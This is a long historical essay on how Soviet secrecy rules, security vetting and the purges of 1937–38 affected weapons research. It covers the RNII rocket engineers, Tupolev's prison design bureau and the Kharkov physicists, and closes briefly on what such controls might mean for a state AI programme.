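# What surveillance, purges and suspicion cost Soviet secret science

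## How the Soviet state controlled its secret science

Soviet secret science was the research and engineering that the state kept from public view, especially its work on weapons. It produced an atomic bomb by 1949 and the first artificial satellite in 1957. The state arrested many of the engineers and scientists its weapons depended on and made some of them work as prisoners. It also told biologists which theory of heredity to teach and had the secret police supervise its laboratories.

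The Soviet state controlled its secret science through secrecy, repression and ideological control, and a government can use any one of these without the others. Secrecy means rules on who may read a document, enter a laboratory or talk to a foreigner. Repression means arrest, execution and forced labour, including work in prison design bureaus, which were research offices that the secret police staffed with convicts. Ideological control means party rulings on what a science may say. The best-known case is Lysenkoism, the party-backed doctrine of the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics based on genes and chromosomes.

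The secret police carried out the repression and guarded the secrets. David-Fox (2023), in *Into and Beyond the Stalinist Model of Secret Policing*, traces their history from 20 December 1917, when Feliks Dzerzhinsky joined the new Extraordinary Commission, or Cheka, to August 1991, when the KGB's chairman helped to lead a failed coup. The Cheka became the GPU in 1922 and later the OGPU. In 1934 the NKVD took over the OGPU's functions and, according to Infoplease's *secret police*, also ran the labour camps and the regular police. After the Second World War the MGB handled state security, while the MVD, the interior ministry, kept the camps. The KGB followed in March 1954.

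### The charge of wrecking

The first Soviet show trials targeted engineers, not party rivals or foreign agents, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Russia's century of scientific autarky*. For the Shakhty trial of 1928, named after a coal-mining town, the secret police arrested 53 "bourgeois specialists", people with a technical education and the wrong class background. Twenty confessed, the court sentenced eleven to death, and the state shot five. The trial of a supposed "Industrial Party" of engineers followed in 1930.

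The charge was wrecking, the crime of deliberate economic or technical sabotage. Article 58-7 of the Russian criminal code applied it to anyone who undermined state industry, transport or finance for a counter-revolutionary purpose. The code defined that purpose broadly enough to include an intention of "weakening" Soviet authority, in the translation in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *First Soviet Criminal Code*. A court could impose the death penalty (JDoc, 2024), and the minimum sentence was three years in prison if it found mitigating circumstances.

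A wrecker differed from an engineer who had made a mistake only in intent, which was hard to prove from the damage. A turbine that seizes looks much the same whether its designer misjudged a bearing or meant it to fail. Investigators therefore needed another kind of proof, and JDoc lists confessions extracted under pressure among the typical features of these cases. Engineers were vulnerable whenever something broke, because their superiors also had to account for the failure, and blaming sabotage protected everyone except the accused. An engineer who reported a fault early gave investigators the start of a case against him, but the case would be stronger if he kept quiet and the machine failed. These risks can be inferred from the law and the way the police applied it, but case histories are needed to show how engineers actually behaved.

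The offence remained in law for decades after the show trials. According to Russian Life (2022), the 1960 criminal code included it, with a penalty of up to 15 years, and it was still in force in Russia until 1996.

### From the Great Terror to the KGB

Repression reached its height in the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938, when Nikolai Yezhov headed the NKVD. The economic historian Mark Harrison writes in *Secrecy and State Capacity* (2017) that the secret police executed hundreds of thousands of people, including tens of thousands of party members, on the vaguest suspicions and in complete secrecy. In Leningrad alone, the police arrested more than 100 physicists in those two years, according to a New Statesman review (2016) of Simon Ings's history *Stalin and the Scientists*. The terror does not seem to have had a scientific logic; the political scientist Paul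 Musgrave, also reviewing Ings's book, describes scientists caught up in informing and score-settling.

Ideological control followed a different timeline from the executions. According to Ings, psychoanalysis lost its standing in the 1920s because Leon Trotsky had spoken up for it just as Stalin was defeating him. Musgrave writes that anti-Western thinking did not cripple science until the late 1930s. The party gave Lysenko its full backing only in 1948, ten years after the executions had peaked.

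Secrecy was also tightening by then. Evgenia Lezina's *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy* (2020), an archival study of KGB orders and manuals, connects the change with preparations for the first nuclear test. A decree of 9 June 1947 set severe penalties for officials who disclosed secrets through carelessness. The government also gave itself the power to declare virtually any information secret, and it told the censors to watch scientific and technical literature more closely. The new handling rules of March 1948 were themselves top secret, so, as Harrison points out, officials cleared only for "secret" papers could not read the rules they had to obey.

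Mass terror ended after Stalin died in March 1953, and the party announced that it would now coerce individual offenders rather than whole classes. Lezina argues that the regime of secrecy, the rules governing secret papers and secret work, then took over much of terror's role. An engineer in 1938 had reason to fear arrest, while one in 1978 was more likely to fear losing his security clearance and therefore his career.

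The secrecy rules kept growing. The official list of state secrets had 12 sections in 1926 and 146 in 1980, and from 1959 the list was itself a secret. The handling instruction grew from 27 pages in 1929 to 222 in 1987, and this longest version dates from Mikhail Gorbachev's years of openness. As early as 1960, the KGB's governing board complained that mass checks often turned into "an empty formality", yet by the mid-1980s the KGB was carrying out up to 2.5 million a year. The economist Anders Åslund (2023), reviewing Harrison's later book on the subject, finds that secrecy grew until Stalin's death and eased only a little before the late 1980s.

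### First departments and clearance

From 1922 every Soviet enterprise, office and institute had a secret department, which the state renamed the first department in 1965. Its staff registered, copied, distributed and stored all secret papers, and employees could get these papers only from them. Lezina finds these departments in bakeries and dairies as well as weapons plants. Most of the staff were not KGB officers, though their colleagues assumed they were. But the secret police had a say in who ran the department and often recruited informers there.

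Secret facilities also had a deputy director for the regime, who commanded the first department, the guards and the cipher staff. Nuclear facilities got this post in 1947, missile plants in 1955 and the rest of the defence industry in 1963. The deputy director was usually an undercover KGB officer, who could recruit his own agents among the employees.

Clearance, the official permission to work with secrets, had three main levels, for papers marked "secret", "top secret" and "of special importance". A physicist who wanted a post at one of the upper two levels wrote an autobiography, filled in a questionnaire and listed his close relatives. The personnel department passed the file to the first department, which sent it to the secret police. From 1965 the secret police searched police and security records for the previous five years wherever he had lived and worked. They also checked foreign-intelligence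 files if he or a relative had travelled abroad on business. The process began again if he later married.

Until 1972 the written grounds for refusing access were vague. That year's instruction named several, including contact with relatives in capitalist countries, contact with foreigners outside official duties, and continuing ties to close relatives convicted of grave state crimes. It also kept a catch-all that let the KGB refuse anyone whose access it found undesirable. Nobody was allowed to tell the applicant that the KGB had turned him down, so his manager had to invent another reason. The chemist Vil Mirzayanov, who spent 34 years at a Moscow chemical weapons institute, concluded in his memoirs that the KGB regarded everyone as a potential traitor.

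### Need-to-know and right-to-know

In May 1927 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, resolved that officials should disclose a secret only to people who absolutely had to know it, so clearance alone did not entitle anyone to see it. This need-to-know principle, applied strictly, leads to compartmentalisation, the division of work so that each person knows only what their task requires.

Soviet officials applied secrecy very strictly, even to one another. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* describes how, in August 1948, the Finance Ministry was drawing up the national budget and asked the MVD to confirm how many camp prisoners and guards the state was paying to keep. The MVD refused because too many finance and bank staff would then learn the figure. In a research programme, such secrecy can keep one team from learning why another team's test failed.

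American officials also work by need-to-know, but according to Harrison (2013), in *Accounting for Secrets*, American rules balance this with a right-to-know. Harry Truman's 1951 order presumed that officials would eventually declassify secret papers, and a 1972 order appealed to the value of an "informed citizenry". In the Soviet system nobody had a right to know anything. Superiors granted access at their discretion and could withdraw it. Harrison compares the two codes as follows.

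| Feature of the code | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Values an informed citizenry | Yes | No |
| Presumes eventual disclosure | Yes | No |
| Treats the existence of a secret as secret | Not from 1953 to 1982 | Yes |
| Allows requests for declassification | Since 1966 | No |
| Discloses how much officials classify | Since 1979 | No |
| Sets targets for declassification | Since 2010 | No |
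| Leaves room for challenge in the media and in law | Yes | No |
| Is open to over-classification | Yes | Yes |

These are rules, and practice is harder to compare. Harrison reports that about 1.5 percent of Americans held a clearance in 2011, against an estimated 0.8 percent of people in Soviet Lithuania in the 1970s. Refusals ran at around 7 percent in Lithuania and, he suggests, well below 5 percent in America. The comparison is weak evidence, because the dates are decades apart and Lithuania was a small border republic with little defence industry. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that the Soviet state cleared a larger share of its people, and to look for the contrast somewhere other than in the amount of vetting. An American outside the compartment could contest a classification in public, while a Soviet citizen in the same position was not supposed to know that the classification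 existed.

### What control bought

The system was very good at keeping secrets from the public. Harrison finds few leaks in the whole of Soviet history, even though the state hid enormous facts for decades, including the famines of 1933 and 1947, the killings of 1937 and 1938, the scale of forced labour, the losses of the Second World War, the size of the military budget and the existence of some cities. He also finds that the censors suppressed mentions of their own office, Glavlit. Its name almost disappears from a digitised collection of 600,000 Russian books between the late 1930s and the late 1980s.

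Specialists abroad underestimated how many Soviet decrees went unpublished. The historian R. W. Davies and his colleagues had known of 3,990 decrees that the central government and its main economic committee published between 1930 and 1941, and thought these were a large part of the total. The archives showed that the two bodies had issued 32,415, so only about one in eight had been public. Many of the unpublished decrees were probably routine, since most carried only the marking "for official use only", but more than 5,000 were top secret and went to a handful of top officials.

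Some of this success depended on controlling the copying of documents. In the early 1950s Vladimir Fridkin, an engineer at the Institute of Crystallography, designed a Soviet photocopier, and his colleagues began asking him to copy articles from foreign journals. When the KGB noticed, it ordered the machine dismantled and halted its development. The control worked as intended, but the institute lost a useful invention and easier access to foreign science.

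There is much less evidence that secrecy stopped spies than that it kept the public ignorant. Lezina reports that in 1986 the Ukrainian KGB, which covered 2,413 economic facilities, claimed to have stopped five attempts by employees to pass secrets abroad. It opened ten preliminary files on treason by espionage and 285 on anti-Soviet agitation, so a good deal of its effort went into monitoring people's opinions. Strict secrecy may have deterred spies, or there may never have been many.

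### Cost against what, and cost to what

Any estimate of the harm these controls did depends on what would have happened without the arrest, rule or policy in question. The harm might look huge when compared with a Soviet Union that had no secrecy at all. If the comparison is with the American system, which also vetted people and divided up their work, only the harm from Soviet controls that went further counts. Harrison's *Secret Leviathan* describes a trade-off in which a little secrecy strengthens a state, but more of it begins to reduce what the state can do. Åslund doubts that even a little secrecy helps. He objects that the Nordic countries have practised extreme openness since the eighteenth century and have the most capable governments in the world. His examples come from open civil government, so they are weak evidence about a bomb laboratory, but he is right that the benefit of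 modest secrecy needs evidence as much as the harm of excessive secrecy does. Soviet rulers wanted to protect the regime, and Harrison does not think they were irrational to accept lower efficiency in return, so a loss to science does not prove that they miscalculated.

A control can ruin a programme's safety work without harming its capability, or the reverse. Capability here means the power to deliver working technology on time, and safety work means finding, reporting and correcting hazards before they do harm. Lezina finds that in the early 1980s, ministries' lists of secret information included data on accidents, explosions and fires, and even a ministry's total of fatal injuries at work. Under such a rule, a plant could meet every delivery date while engineers elsewhere never learned about its accidents.

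A government that wants to keep its most powerful AI systems from rivals is likely to use vetting, compartmentalisation and surveillance of staff. People planning a state AI programme therefore need to know how far such measures would slow the work, and whether researchers subject to them would still report a dangerous result.

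## What the arrests of 1937 and 1938 did to research

During the Great Terror, the secret police arrested designers of Soviet rockets, aircraft and radar, along with some of the country's best physicists. The record is fullest for the rocket engineers, whose projects historians can follow one by one through the arrests. German engineers were working on similar problems in the same years, and their progress gives at least a rough idea of what the Soviet engineers might have achieved if they had stayed free.

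### The rocket institute

In September 1933 the Soviet military merged two rocket groups to form the Reactive Scientific Research Institute in Moscow, usually known by its Russian initials, RNII. Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, who was in charge of the Red Army's weapons, had pushed for the merger. One was the Gas Dynamics Laboratory in Leningrad, which developed small solid-fuel rockets for the artillery and also employed Valentin Glushko, a young designer of liquid-fuel engines. The other, GIRD in Moscow, had begun as a club of spaceflight enthusiasts and that August had launched the first Soviet liquid-fuel rocket to a height of about 400 metres.

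Ivan Kleimyonov, from the Leningrad laboratory, became director, and Sergei Korolev of GIRD became his deputy. They fell out within months. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *History of the Rocket Research Institute, RNII*, Korolev wrote a harsh report in January 1934 demanding that Kleimyonov sack the whole management of the production shop. Kleimyonov responded by asking the party's Central Committee to sack Korolev. Georgy Langemak, a solid-fuel specialist, replaced Korolev as deputy, and Korolev was demoted to running the work on winged missiles.

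The engineers also quarrelled over propellants. A liquid-fuel rocket carries its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets the fuel burn. Glushko wanted nitric acid, which was cheap, easy to get in Leningrad and needed no complicated ignition system. Others wanted liquid oxygen, which gives more thrust per kilogram of propellant but boils away unless engineers keep it extremely cold. The space historian Siddiqi (2014) writes in *Fighting Each Other* that the argument almost split the institute, and that many engineers left in disgust when a rival propellant won favour.

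The secret police arrested Tukhachevsky in May 1937, early in a wider purge of army officers, and he was shot in June. In the autumn they arrested Kleimyonov and Langemak, who led the institute Tukhachevsky had sponsored. Langemak confessed under torture and named Glushko as a fellow conspirator. Kleimyonov and Langemak were executed in January 1938.

In February the institute's technical council met to discuss Glushko. His colleagues accused him of having links with "enemies of the people", giving away military secrets and avoiding public work, and at a second meeting all but one of them denounced him. The police arrested him on 23 March. Korolev had said publicly that he could not believe Glushko was a wrecker, which drew suspicion onto Korolev too. Four senior engineers signed a letter against Korolev, and the police arrested him on 27 June.

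Korolev was charged with destroying a rocket-powered glider that was intact in the institute's hangar. He and Glushko were also held responsible for all the mistakes and disruptions at the test stands. New engines normally fail many times before they work, so any honest engine designer in the country could have faced the same charge.

Korolev's demotion in 1934 probably saved his life. The police killed the director and the deputy who had replaced Korolev, while Korolev and Glushko, who ranked one level lower, received prison terms.

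### Korolev's six years as a prisoner

Korolev signed a confession after being beaten, and in September 1938 a military court sentenced him to ten years in a labour camp. Two celebrated pilots, Valentina Grizodubova and Mikhail Gromov, joined his mother in asking the party to review the case. Lavrenty Beria, who had taken over the secret police from Yezhov, agreed because he wanted to look humane. In June 1939 a higher court called for a new trial, but twelve days earlier Korolev had left for the Kolyma goldfields in the far north-east.

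He dug at a gold mine there from August to December 1939 and lost half his teeth to scurvy. The camp held 600 prisoners when he arrived, and 200 of them were alive when he left. The police brought him back to Moscow, where he received a new sentence of eight years.

In September 1940 Korolev entered a prison design bureau under the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev, who had once taught him. He worked on Tupolev's bomber until November 1942, when the police granted his requests to return to rocket engines and moved him to a plant in Kazan. Glushko, also a prisoner, led a team there that built small rockets to help propeller aircraft take off. The state freed Korolev in July 1944.

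After his arrest, Korolev did no engineering for more than two years, then spent two years working on another designer's aircraft. He returned to rockets four and a half years after the arrest, and even then he was building boosters for propeller planes. Whether this set Soviet rocketry back as much as it did Korolev depends on what happened to the projects he left behind.

### What stopped and what went on

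The chronology in RussianSpaceWeb makes it possible to compare projects before and after the arrests.

| Project | Before the arrests | After the arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Winged missile 216 | Two failed launches in 1936; apparently abandoned early in 1937 | No work left to interrupt |
| Winged missile 212 | Catapult failures in 1936; explosion on the test bench in May 1938 | Two flights in 1939, both off course; then abandoned |
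| Rocket glider RP-318 | Engine tests from December 1937; approval for a field test in May 1938 | In storage from July 1938, with no progress until December; first powered flight in February 1940 |
| Solid-fuel barrage rockets | Aircraft versions already well developed | Air combat in 1939; truck launcher in action from July 1941 |

The winged missiles are poor evidence that the arrests damaged research. Korolev's team had been trying since 1934 to make such missiles fly straight, and two early designs had already failed. Under the engineers who took over, Missile 212 took off successfully on both its flights in 1939 but then veered off course, much the same problem as before. Korolev might have fixed it with more time, but he had not done so in four years.

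The glider looks more like a real loss. Korolev signed off its field test on 26 May 1938, a month before his arrest. When work resumed, a competing team replaced Glushko's engine with one by Leonid Dushkin and test-fired it around 100 times. The glider first flew under power 21 months after Korolev's sign-off. If his test would have led straight to a flight, the arrests delayed the project by up to 21 months. But some of that time went into the new engine, and the old one might also have had problems.

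Even here, it is hard to be sure that Korolev's arrest stopped work on his glider. Harrison (2000), in *New postwar branches of defence industry (1)*, dates the suspension to June 1938, a few days before the arrest, and gives the apparent reason as a need to concentrate money on weapons of more immediate use. RussianSpaceWeb dates the order to put the glider in storage to 14 July, after the arrest, in which case the institute's managers may simply have wanted nothing to do with a prisoner's aircraft. The two motives are difficult to separate in any case because, according to one account that Harrison cites, the police accused Korolev of a "criminal lack of results".

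Work on solid-fuel rockets continued almost without interruption. Soviet fighters fired them at Japanese aircraft in the summer of 1939. The institute's engineers then finished a truck-mounted launcher, the BM-13, which soldiers called the Katyusha. It went into action on 14 July 1941 against German troops gathering at a railway junction near Orsha. Each rocket carried a 22-kilogram warhead about five kilometres. Langemak, who had designed the weapon, had been dead for three and a half years, and the credit went to Andrei Kostikov, the institute's new head.

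Harrison observes that the police showed little bias between engineers on different lines of work, but that the state did favor some projects over others. The army wanted rocket artillery for the war it expected. It had much less use for liquid-fuel rockets, whose designers had a reputation as dreamers who wanted to go into space (Harrison thinks there was a fair amount of truth in this). A weapon the army wanted could survive the execution of its designer. Projects with little support were already in danger before the arrests, so a list of stalled projects overstates the effect of the arrests alone.

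### Denunciation as a weapon in technical disputes

Soviet weapons designers normally settled disagreements by competing. Harrison describes how rival bureaus designed aircraft, tanks and guns, while the army chose between their designs and insisted on high standards. He finds that this system failed when a project was too expensive for rivals to run side by side or when political coercion decided the contest, both of which were true of liquid-fuel rocketry.

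An engineer who was losing a design dispute could report his rival to the police for wrecking, even if his own engine was no better. He needed only a failed test, which any engine programme could supply, and a story about bad intent. If the police believed him, or found it convenient to, the rival disappeared, his technical case was dropped, and the accuser might take over the rival's post, staff and budget.

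Professional rivalry probably played a part in the arrests at the rocket institute. Siddiqi writes that fights over propellants "added poison" to the terror, in which the police forced Korolev and Glushko to denounce each other. Kostikov became deputy director within two weeks of Kleimyonov's arrest and later took the top job. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Russian historians suspect that he might have inspired the arrests to advance his career. Dushkin's engine replaced Glushko's in the glider, so at least one competing design gained from an arrest, but this does not prove that Dushkin had sought one.

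On 15 January 1957, Korolev and Glushko wrote to the *Great Soviet Encyclopedia* that Kostikov had made "great efforts" to have the institute's leading figures arrested and convicted. *Andrei Kostikov, Sergei Korolev and Russial encycl* (2021) quotes the letter, but it is a page on the self-publishing site Proza.ru and would be a weak source for anything contentious. The two men had been there and had suffered for it, but they were also arguing about credit, since they named Langemak as the main author of the new weapon. Their letter is therefore better evidence of what they believed about Kostikov than of what he did.

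The range of victims also casts doubt on rivalry as an explanation for the arrests as a whole. If one technical faction had used the police to destroy another, the victims should have come mostly from one side. Those arrested included Kleimyonov and Langemak, who favoured solid fuel; Glushko, who favoured nitric acid; and Korolev, who wanted rocket aircraft. Mikhail Tikhonravov, who persisted with liquid oxygen after Glushko had chosen nitric acid, stayed free. This pattern fits better with an attack on Tukhachevsky's associates that spread as tortured prisoners named more people. Rivals may have influenced which engineers were arrested once the attack had begun.

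The victims could not always tell whether a colleague had accused them out of malice or in a forced confession. In October 1939 Korolev wrote from Kolyma to the chief prosecutor that Kleimyonov, Langemak and Glushko had slandered him. He did not know that Kleimyonov and Langemak were dead, and presumably he did not know what the police had done to get their statements.

Rivalry could do great damage without any arrests. Most of Siddiqi's chapter concerns the N-1, the giant rocket meant to take cosmonauts to the Moon. In the early 1960s Korolev and Glushko had another version of their old quarrel, with Korolev now committed to liquid oxygen and Glushko still against it. Nobody went to prison, but the two men eventually stopped speaking, Korolev carried on without the country's leading engine designer, and the N-1 programme ended after a series of explosions. Some of the harm the police seem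 to have done in the 1930s might therefore have come from the quarrels anyway, but the police also prevented the losers from taking their ideas to another bureau.

### Aircraft designers

The police arrested Tupolev on 21 October 1937, along with Vladimir Petlyakov and other leaders of TsAGI, the central institute for aerodynamics. Tupolev had designed the TB-3 heavy bomber and many of the period's other large aircraft. The charges were sabotage, espionage and helping the Russian Fascist Party. According to the VVS Air War blog article *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2*, the police accused dozens of other prominent people in the industry, including engineers at the Kharkov Aviation Institute and managers at the Smolensk aircraft factory, and the state executed many of them.

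The others were kept from their work for a time. Leonid Kerber, who later became Tupolev's deputy for aircraft equipment, is a typical example. Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich* dates his arrest to 30 April 1938. He got eight years for sabotage and "criminal agitation" and went to a camp in the Arkhangelsk region. Early in 1940 the police transferred him to Tupolev's prison bureau. They released him in May 1941, and he stayed at the bureau as a civilian. The aircraft industry lost about twenty months of his work between his arrest and his transfer to the prison bureau.

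In 1939 and 1940, the state was trying to recover specialists it had imprisoned. Stalin had Tupolev draw up a list of those who could be useful to the aircraft industry. One former prisoner remembered 25 names on it and another remembered 200. Korolev was on the list, and it got him out of a Moscow prison. The effort to recover these specialists shows that the arrests had deprived the state of skills it wanted.

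Tupolev spent at least a year in prison before he could design anything. The bomber his team then designed as prisoners first flew in January 1941 but reached the front in large numbers only in June 1944. Some of that delay had other causes. The first version was too complex for conditions at the front, and the German invasion forced the factories to move east.

Aviation coped with its losses better than rocketry, probably because it had more independent design teams. Designers outside prison were working on the Il-2, a ground-attack aircraft that became far more important in the war than Tupolev's bomber. Liquid-fuel rocketry had few other teams to continue the work. Some of RNII's liquid-oxygen engineers had moved to a separate army bureau in 1935, but the artillery directorate closed that bureau in 1939 because it saw no military use for liquid-fuel missiles.

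### Radar and the Kharkov physicists

Pavel Oshchepkov, a young engineer in the air defence service, was among the first in the Soviet Union to press for detecting aircraft by radio. Tukhachevsky had supported this work too. The police arrested Oshchepkov in 1937, and he spent much of the next decade in captivity. Engineers elsewhere continued the work, as others did with rocket artillery after Langemak's execution. The military adopted its first radio detection set, the RUS-1, in 1939 and a more advanced pulse radar, the RUS-2, in 1940. The adoption dates are not enough to tell whether the sets would have been ready sooner, or been better, if Oshchepkov had remained at work.

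Outside Leningrad, the arrests damaged physics most at the Ukrainian Physico-Technical Institute in Kharkov, where Lev Shubnikov ran the low-temperature laboratory and Lev Landau led the theorists. Both had resisted the institute's turn towards secret military work, and the police later treated their resistance as sabotage. The police arrested Shubnikov in August 1937. He was shot in November, along with his colleagues Lev Rozenkevich and Vadim Gorsky.

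The police arrested Landau in April 1938 in Moscow, where he had moved to join Pyotr Kapitsa's Institute for Physical Problems. Kapitsa wrote to Stalin at once. A year later he wrote to the head of the government, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he needed Landau to explain some new observations of liquid helium. Beria released Landau in April 1939 on Kapitsa's written guarantee. In 1941 Landau published his theory of why helium flows without friction near absolute zero, part of the work that later won him a Nobel Prize.

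Kapitsa pleaded for Landau, and two famous pilots and a persistent mother pleaded for Korolev. Both men lived long enough for these appeals to work, which took about a year, but the state shot Langemak and Shubnikov within about three months of their arrests. Nothing in these cases suggests that the state considered the value of a scientist's research before killing him.

### How much of the delay came from the arrests

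Harrison's dates do not support a claim as large as HistoryNet's, which puts Korolev's GIRD years ahead of German scientists in much of its work. If GIRD was that far ahead, the arrests lost the Soviet Union a lead in rocketry. But German engineers tested a liquid-fuel rocket in 1931, two years before GIRD did. By the start of the war, the Soviet Union was well ahead in solid-fuel rocket artillery, and Germany was ahead in rocket aircraft and large liquid-fuel rockets.

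The German lead was greatest in the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile. German engineers conceived it in 1936 and tested it in 1942. Its engine produced 25 tons of thrust and carried it about 240 kilometres. When the police arrested Glushko, his engines produced a few hundred kilograms of thrust at most. Soviet specialists who examined captured V-2 parts in 1944 found that the missile was 15 to 20 times more powerful than any liquid-fuel rocket built in their own country. Most of that gap came about because the Germans decided to build a very large missile the year before the arrests began, while Korolev and Glushko were not trying to build anything like it.

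Money explains part of the Soviet lag behind Germany in rocketry. Soviet output per head was about two-fifths of Germany's, and liquid-fuel rockets were extremely expensive. Yet Britain and the United States also trailed Germany in rockets, though Britain's economy was as large as Germany's and richer per head, and the American economy was much larger. War on the Rocks describes Germany as years ahead of all its opponents at the end of the war. Neither Britain nor the United States had executed its rocket engineers, so a country could easily fall behind the V-2 without a terror.

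A lack of suitable alloys and fuels held back Soviet work on the turbojet, which competed with the rocket as a way to make aircraft fly faster. Official caution also mattered. Kapitsa complained that Soviet ideas did not get full support until Western experience had proved them, which he blamed on suspicion of scientists and engineers. Harrison finds it equally plausible that a poor country was sensibly letting richer ones pay to explore new technology so that it could copy what worked. The V-2 was inaccurate, unreliable and ruinously expensive, and Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later counted his support for it among his worst mistakes.

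Harrison concludes that Soviet designers would have lagged significantly less behind Germany in rocket aircraft without the obstacles put in their way, but he thinks it improbable that they would have gone on to build a long-range missile. He finds no way to weigh the effects of money, institutions and policy, because the events were unique and chance played a large part. That seems right for the field as a whole, though estimates for single projects can be a little more definite. The arrests may have delayed the rocket glider by up to 21 months. They did not visibly delay the Katyusha, and they can account for only a small part of the gap between Soviet rockets and the V-2.

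Even the delay to rocket aircraft did little military harm. By 1945 neither the rocket fighter nor the V-2 had changed the course of the war, and the Soviet Union led in artillery rockets, the only kind that mattered on the battlefield.

### Recovery, and the people who did not recover

The later history of Soviet rocketry is the best argument that the damage was recoverable. In February 1944 Stalin's war cabinet set up a new jet propulsion institute, and the state freed its rocket specialists that summer. RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow* calls it remarkable that a government so obsessed with secrecy let hundreds of specialists, many of them recent prisoners, travel to occupied Germany to study the V-2. A joint Soviet and German team launched eleven of the missiles in the autumn of 1947. Soviet engineers had built an improved copy by 1948 and a longer-range missile of their own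 by 1949. In a test in February 1956, according to Siddiqi, one of Korolev's missiles carried a live nuclear warhead almost 1,200 kilometres. The first satellite followed in 1957, twenty years after the arrests at the earlier rocket institute began.

The recovery of Soviet rocketry depended on engineers such as Korolev and Glushko, who came back with their skills and had even worked together for part of their imprisonment. But by then the Soviet Union also had German hardware, documents and engineers. War on the Rocks notes that the memoirs of leading Soviet figures barely mention the several hundred Germans who worked in Soviet rocket facilities. The recovery shows what the survivors could do once someone else had proved that a large missile would fly, but not how far they would have got by 1945 if the police had left them alone.

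A deeper problem with judging the loss by later successes is that only survivors could have any. Two-thirds of the prisoners in Korolev's camp died in the few months he was there. If he had died too, histories would now describe him as the head of a department with some unstable missiles and a glider in storage. A historian would probably conclude that his death had made little difference, because nobody would know to count the first satellite among the losses. The same problem applies to Langemak and Kleimyonov. Others were able to finish Langemak's work on the Katyusha, but he was 39 when he died, and nobody knows what he would have worked on next.

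Soviet rocketry also lost people who stayed away out of fear. In 1929 Alexander Shargey published a study of spaceflight that described how to land on the Moon with one craft waiting in orbit and another going down to the surface, much as American astronauts did forty years later. He had served briefly in the anti-Bolshevik White Army and was living under a dead man's name, Yuri Kondratyuk. He never joined any of the rocket groups because he feared discovery, and he died in the war in 1942.

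Case histories can therefore put a rough limit on how long existing projects were delayed, but they cannot show how many projects never began. Shubnikov's work is a rare case where we can at least see where the research was heading. Shortly before his arrest, he and his colleagues found that some superconducting alloys let a magnetic field in gradually while still carrying current without resistance. Such materials now form the magnets in hospital scanners, and Alexei Abrikosov, a student of Landau's, published the theory of them in 1957. Shubnikov, who would have been 56 that year, might have reached that understanding much earlier or moved on to something else.

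## What the prison design bureaus produced

Prisoners designed some of the bombers, guns and rocket propellants that the Soviet Union used in the Second World War. Their work is the best evidence that the secret police could run research well. But the police had taken many of these people from jobs where they were already developing weapons, so any judgement of the bureaus depends heavily on whether one compares them with a labour camp or with the prisoners' previous jobs.

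### From the Butyrka prison to the Fourth Special Department

By December 1929 the secret police had gathered arrested aircraft and engine designers in Moscow's Butyrka prison, where they worked on new aeroplanes. On 15 May 1930 Genrikh Yagoda, then deputy head of the secret police, and Valerian Kuibyshev, who ran state industry, extended the practice in a secret circular. They wanted convicted wreckers to work mainly on police premises, with official help in setting up experiments.

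The police had caused the shortage they were dealing with. They convicted 1,152 engineers of wrecking in 1931 alone, according to Shevyrin's *Неизвестные страницы судеб ученых особых конструкторских бюро*, a history of the bureaus in the Urals city of Perm. Many had to fell timber or dig canals. A few found camp commanders who could use them. At the Vishera camp in the northern Urals, a former military engineer ran the radio station, while an electrical engineer managed horses and lorries.

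The idea of prison design bureaus was already eight years old by late 1937, but Lateral Magazine's *Science in the Sharashki* says the bureaus began then, when scientists in the Lubyanka prison offered the police a deal to avoid Siberia. Prisoners may well have made such an offer, but the police had already run a laboratory from 1932 to 1936 in a former convent at Suzdal, where about nineteen specialists in plague and tularaemia worked on biological weapons.

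The bureaus grew into a system after the Great Terror had sent many engineers to the camps. In 1938 Beria created a Department of Special Design Bureaus inside the NKVD. An order of January 1939 turned it into the Special Technical Bureau, which was to develop new weapons for the army and navy, and in 1941 it became the Fourth Special Department. In November 1949 the interior ministry ordered new bureaus for civilian research as well, especially in remote regions. The government abolished the department on 30 March 1953, the month Stalin died.

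Each bureau took orders from both industry and the police. *Labour equivalent to a feat*, Nuriev's study of an aircraft-engine bureau in Kazan, explains that the ministry responsible for the industry set the technical tasks, and the prisoners also answered to the director of the factory where they worked. The Fourth Special Department appointed the head of the bureau, a police officer with some technical education who often knew little about the prisoners' field. His main job was to guard them and keep the work secret.

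Most bureaus were small. The figures below come from factory papers and prisoners' memories, and they refer to different years.

| Bureau | Work | Prisoners |
|---|---|---|
| OKB-172, Leningrad, later Perm | Artillery | About 150 |
| OTB-82, Tushino, near Moscow | Aircraft diesel engines | 65 |
| OKB-16, Kazan | Aircraft and rocket engines | 25 to 35 |
| Tupolev's team, Bolshevo, April 1939 | Dive bomber | 24 |
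| OTB-40, Kazan | Gunpowder | About 20 |
| Powder bureau, Perm | Gunpowder | 20 |

The rows cannot be added up to give a total, because the Tushino bureau merged into the Kazan engine bureau in 1941 and Tupolev's was only one of several teams at Bolshevo. *Special Technical Bureau no. 40 in the service of "Katyusha"* (Nuriev and Usmanova, 2021) puts the total at hundreds or even thousands of imprisoned specialists. A more exact figure is not possible because Russian archives still keep many of the files closed.

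### Life inside a bureau

Most of what historians know about daily life in the bureaus comes from memoirs, and Nuriev and Usmanova count only fifty or sixty of them. They think many former prisoners kept quiet for fear of a second arrest. HU OSA's *AS 1201. Tupolevskaia Sharaga* records that by 1971 an engineer's memoir of Tupolev's bureau was circulating in samizdat, the underground copying of banned texts. Kerber, Tupolev's colleague in the bureau, wrote a biography of him in 1973. According to HistoryNet, the state suppressed much of it, and the full text later came out in English as *Stalin's Aviation Gulag*.

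Tupolev's team started work at Bolshevo, north-east of Moscow, in a former labour camp for homeless people. The camp had a barracks, a kitchen and a third building with desks and drawing boards. Barbed wire and thick forest surrounded it.

The food astonished prisoners from ordinary camps. V. N. Yavorsky had been pushing a wheelbarrow on the railway to Vorkuta, in the Arctic, before the police sent him to the artillery bureau, OKB-172. He remembered eating better there than in a sanatorium, with only "bird's milk" missing, a Russian expression for an impossible luxury. Shevyrin adds that the rations were sometimes better than the guards', but warns that almost any food would have impressed a man in Yavorsky's position.

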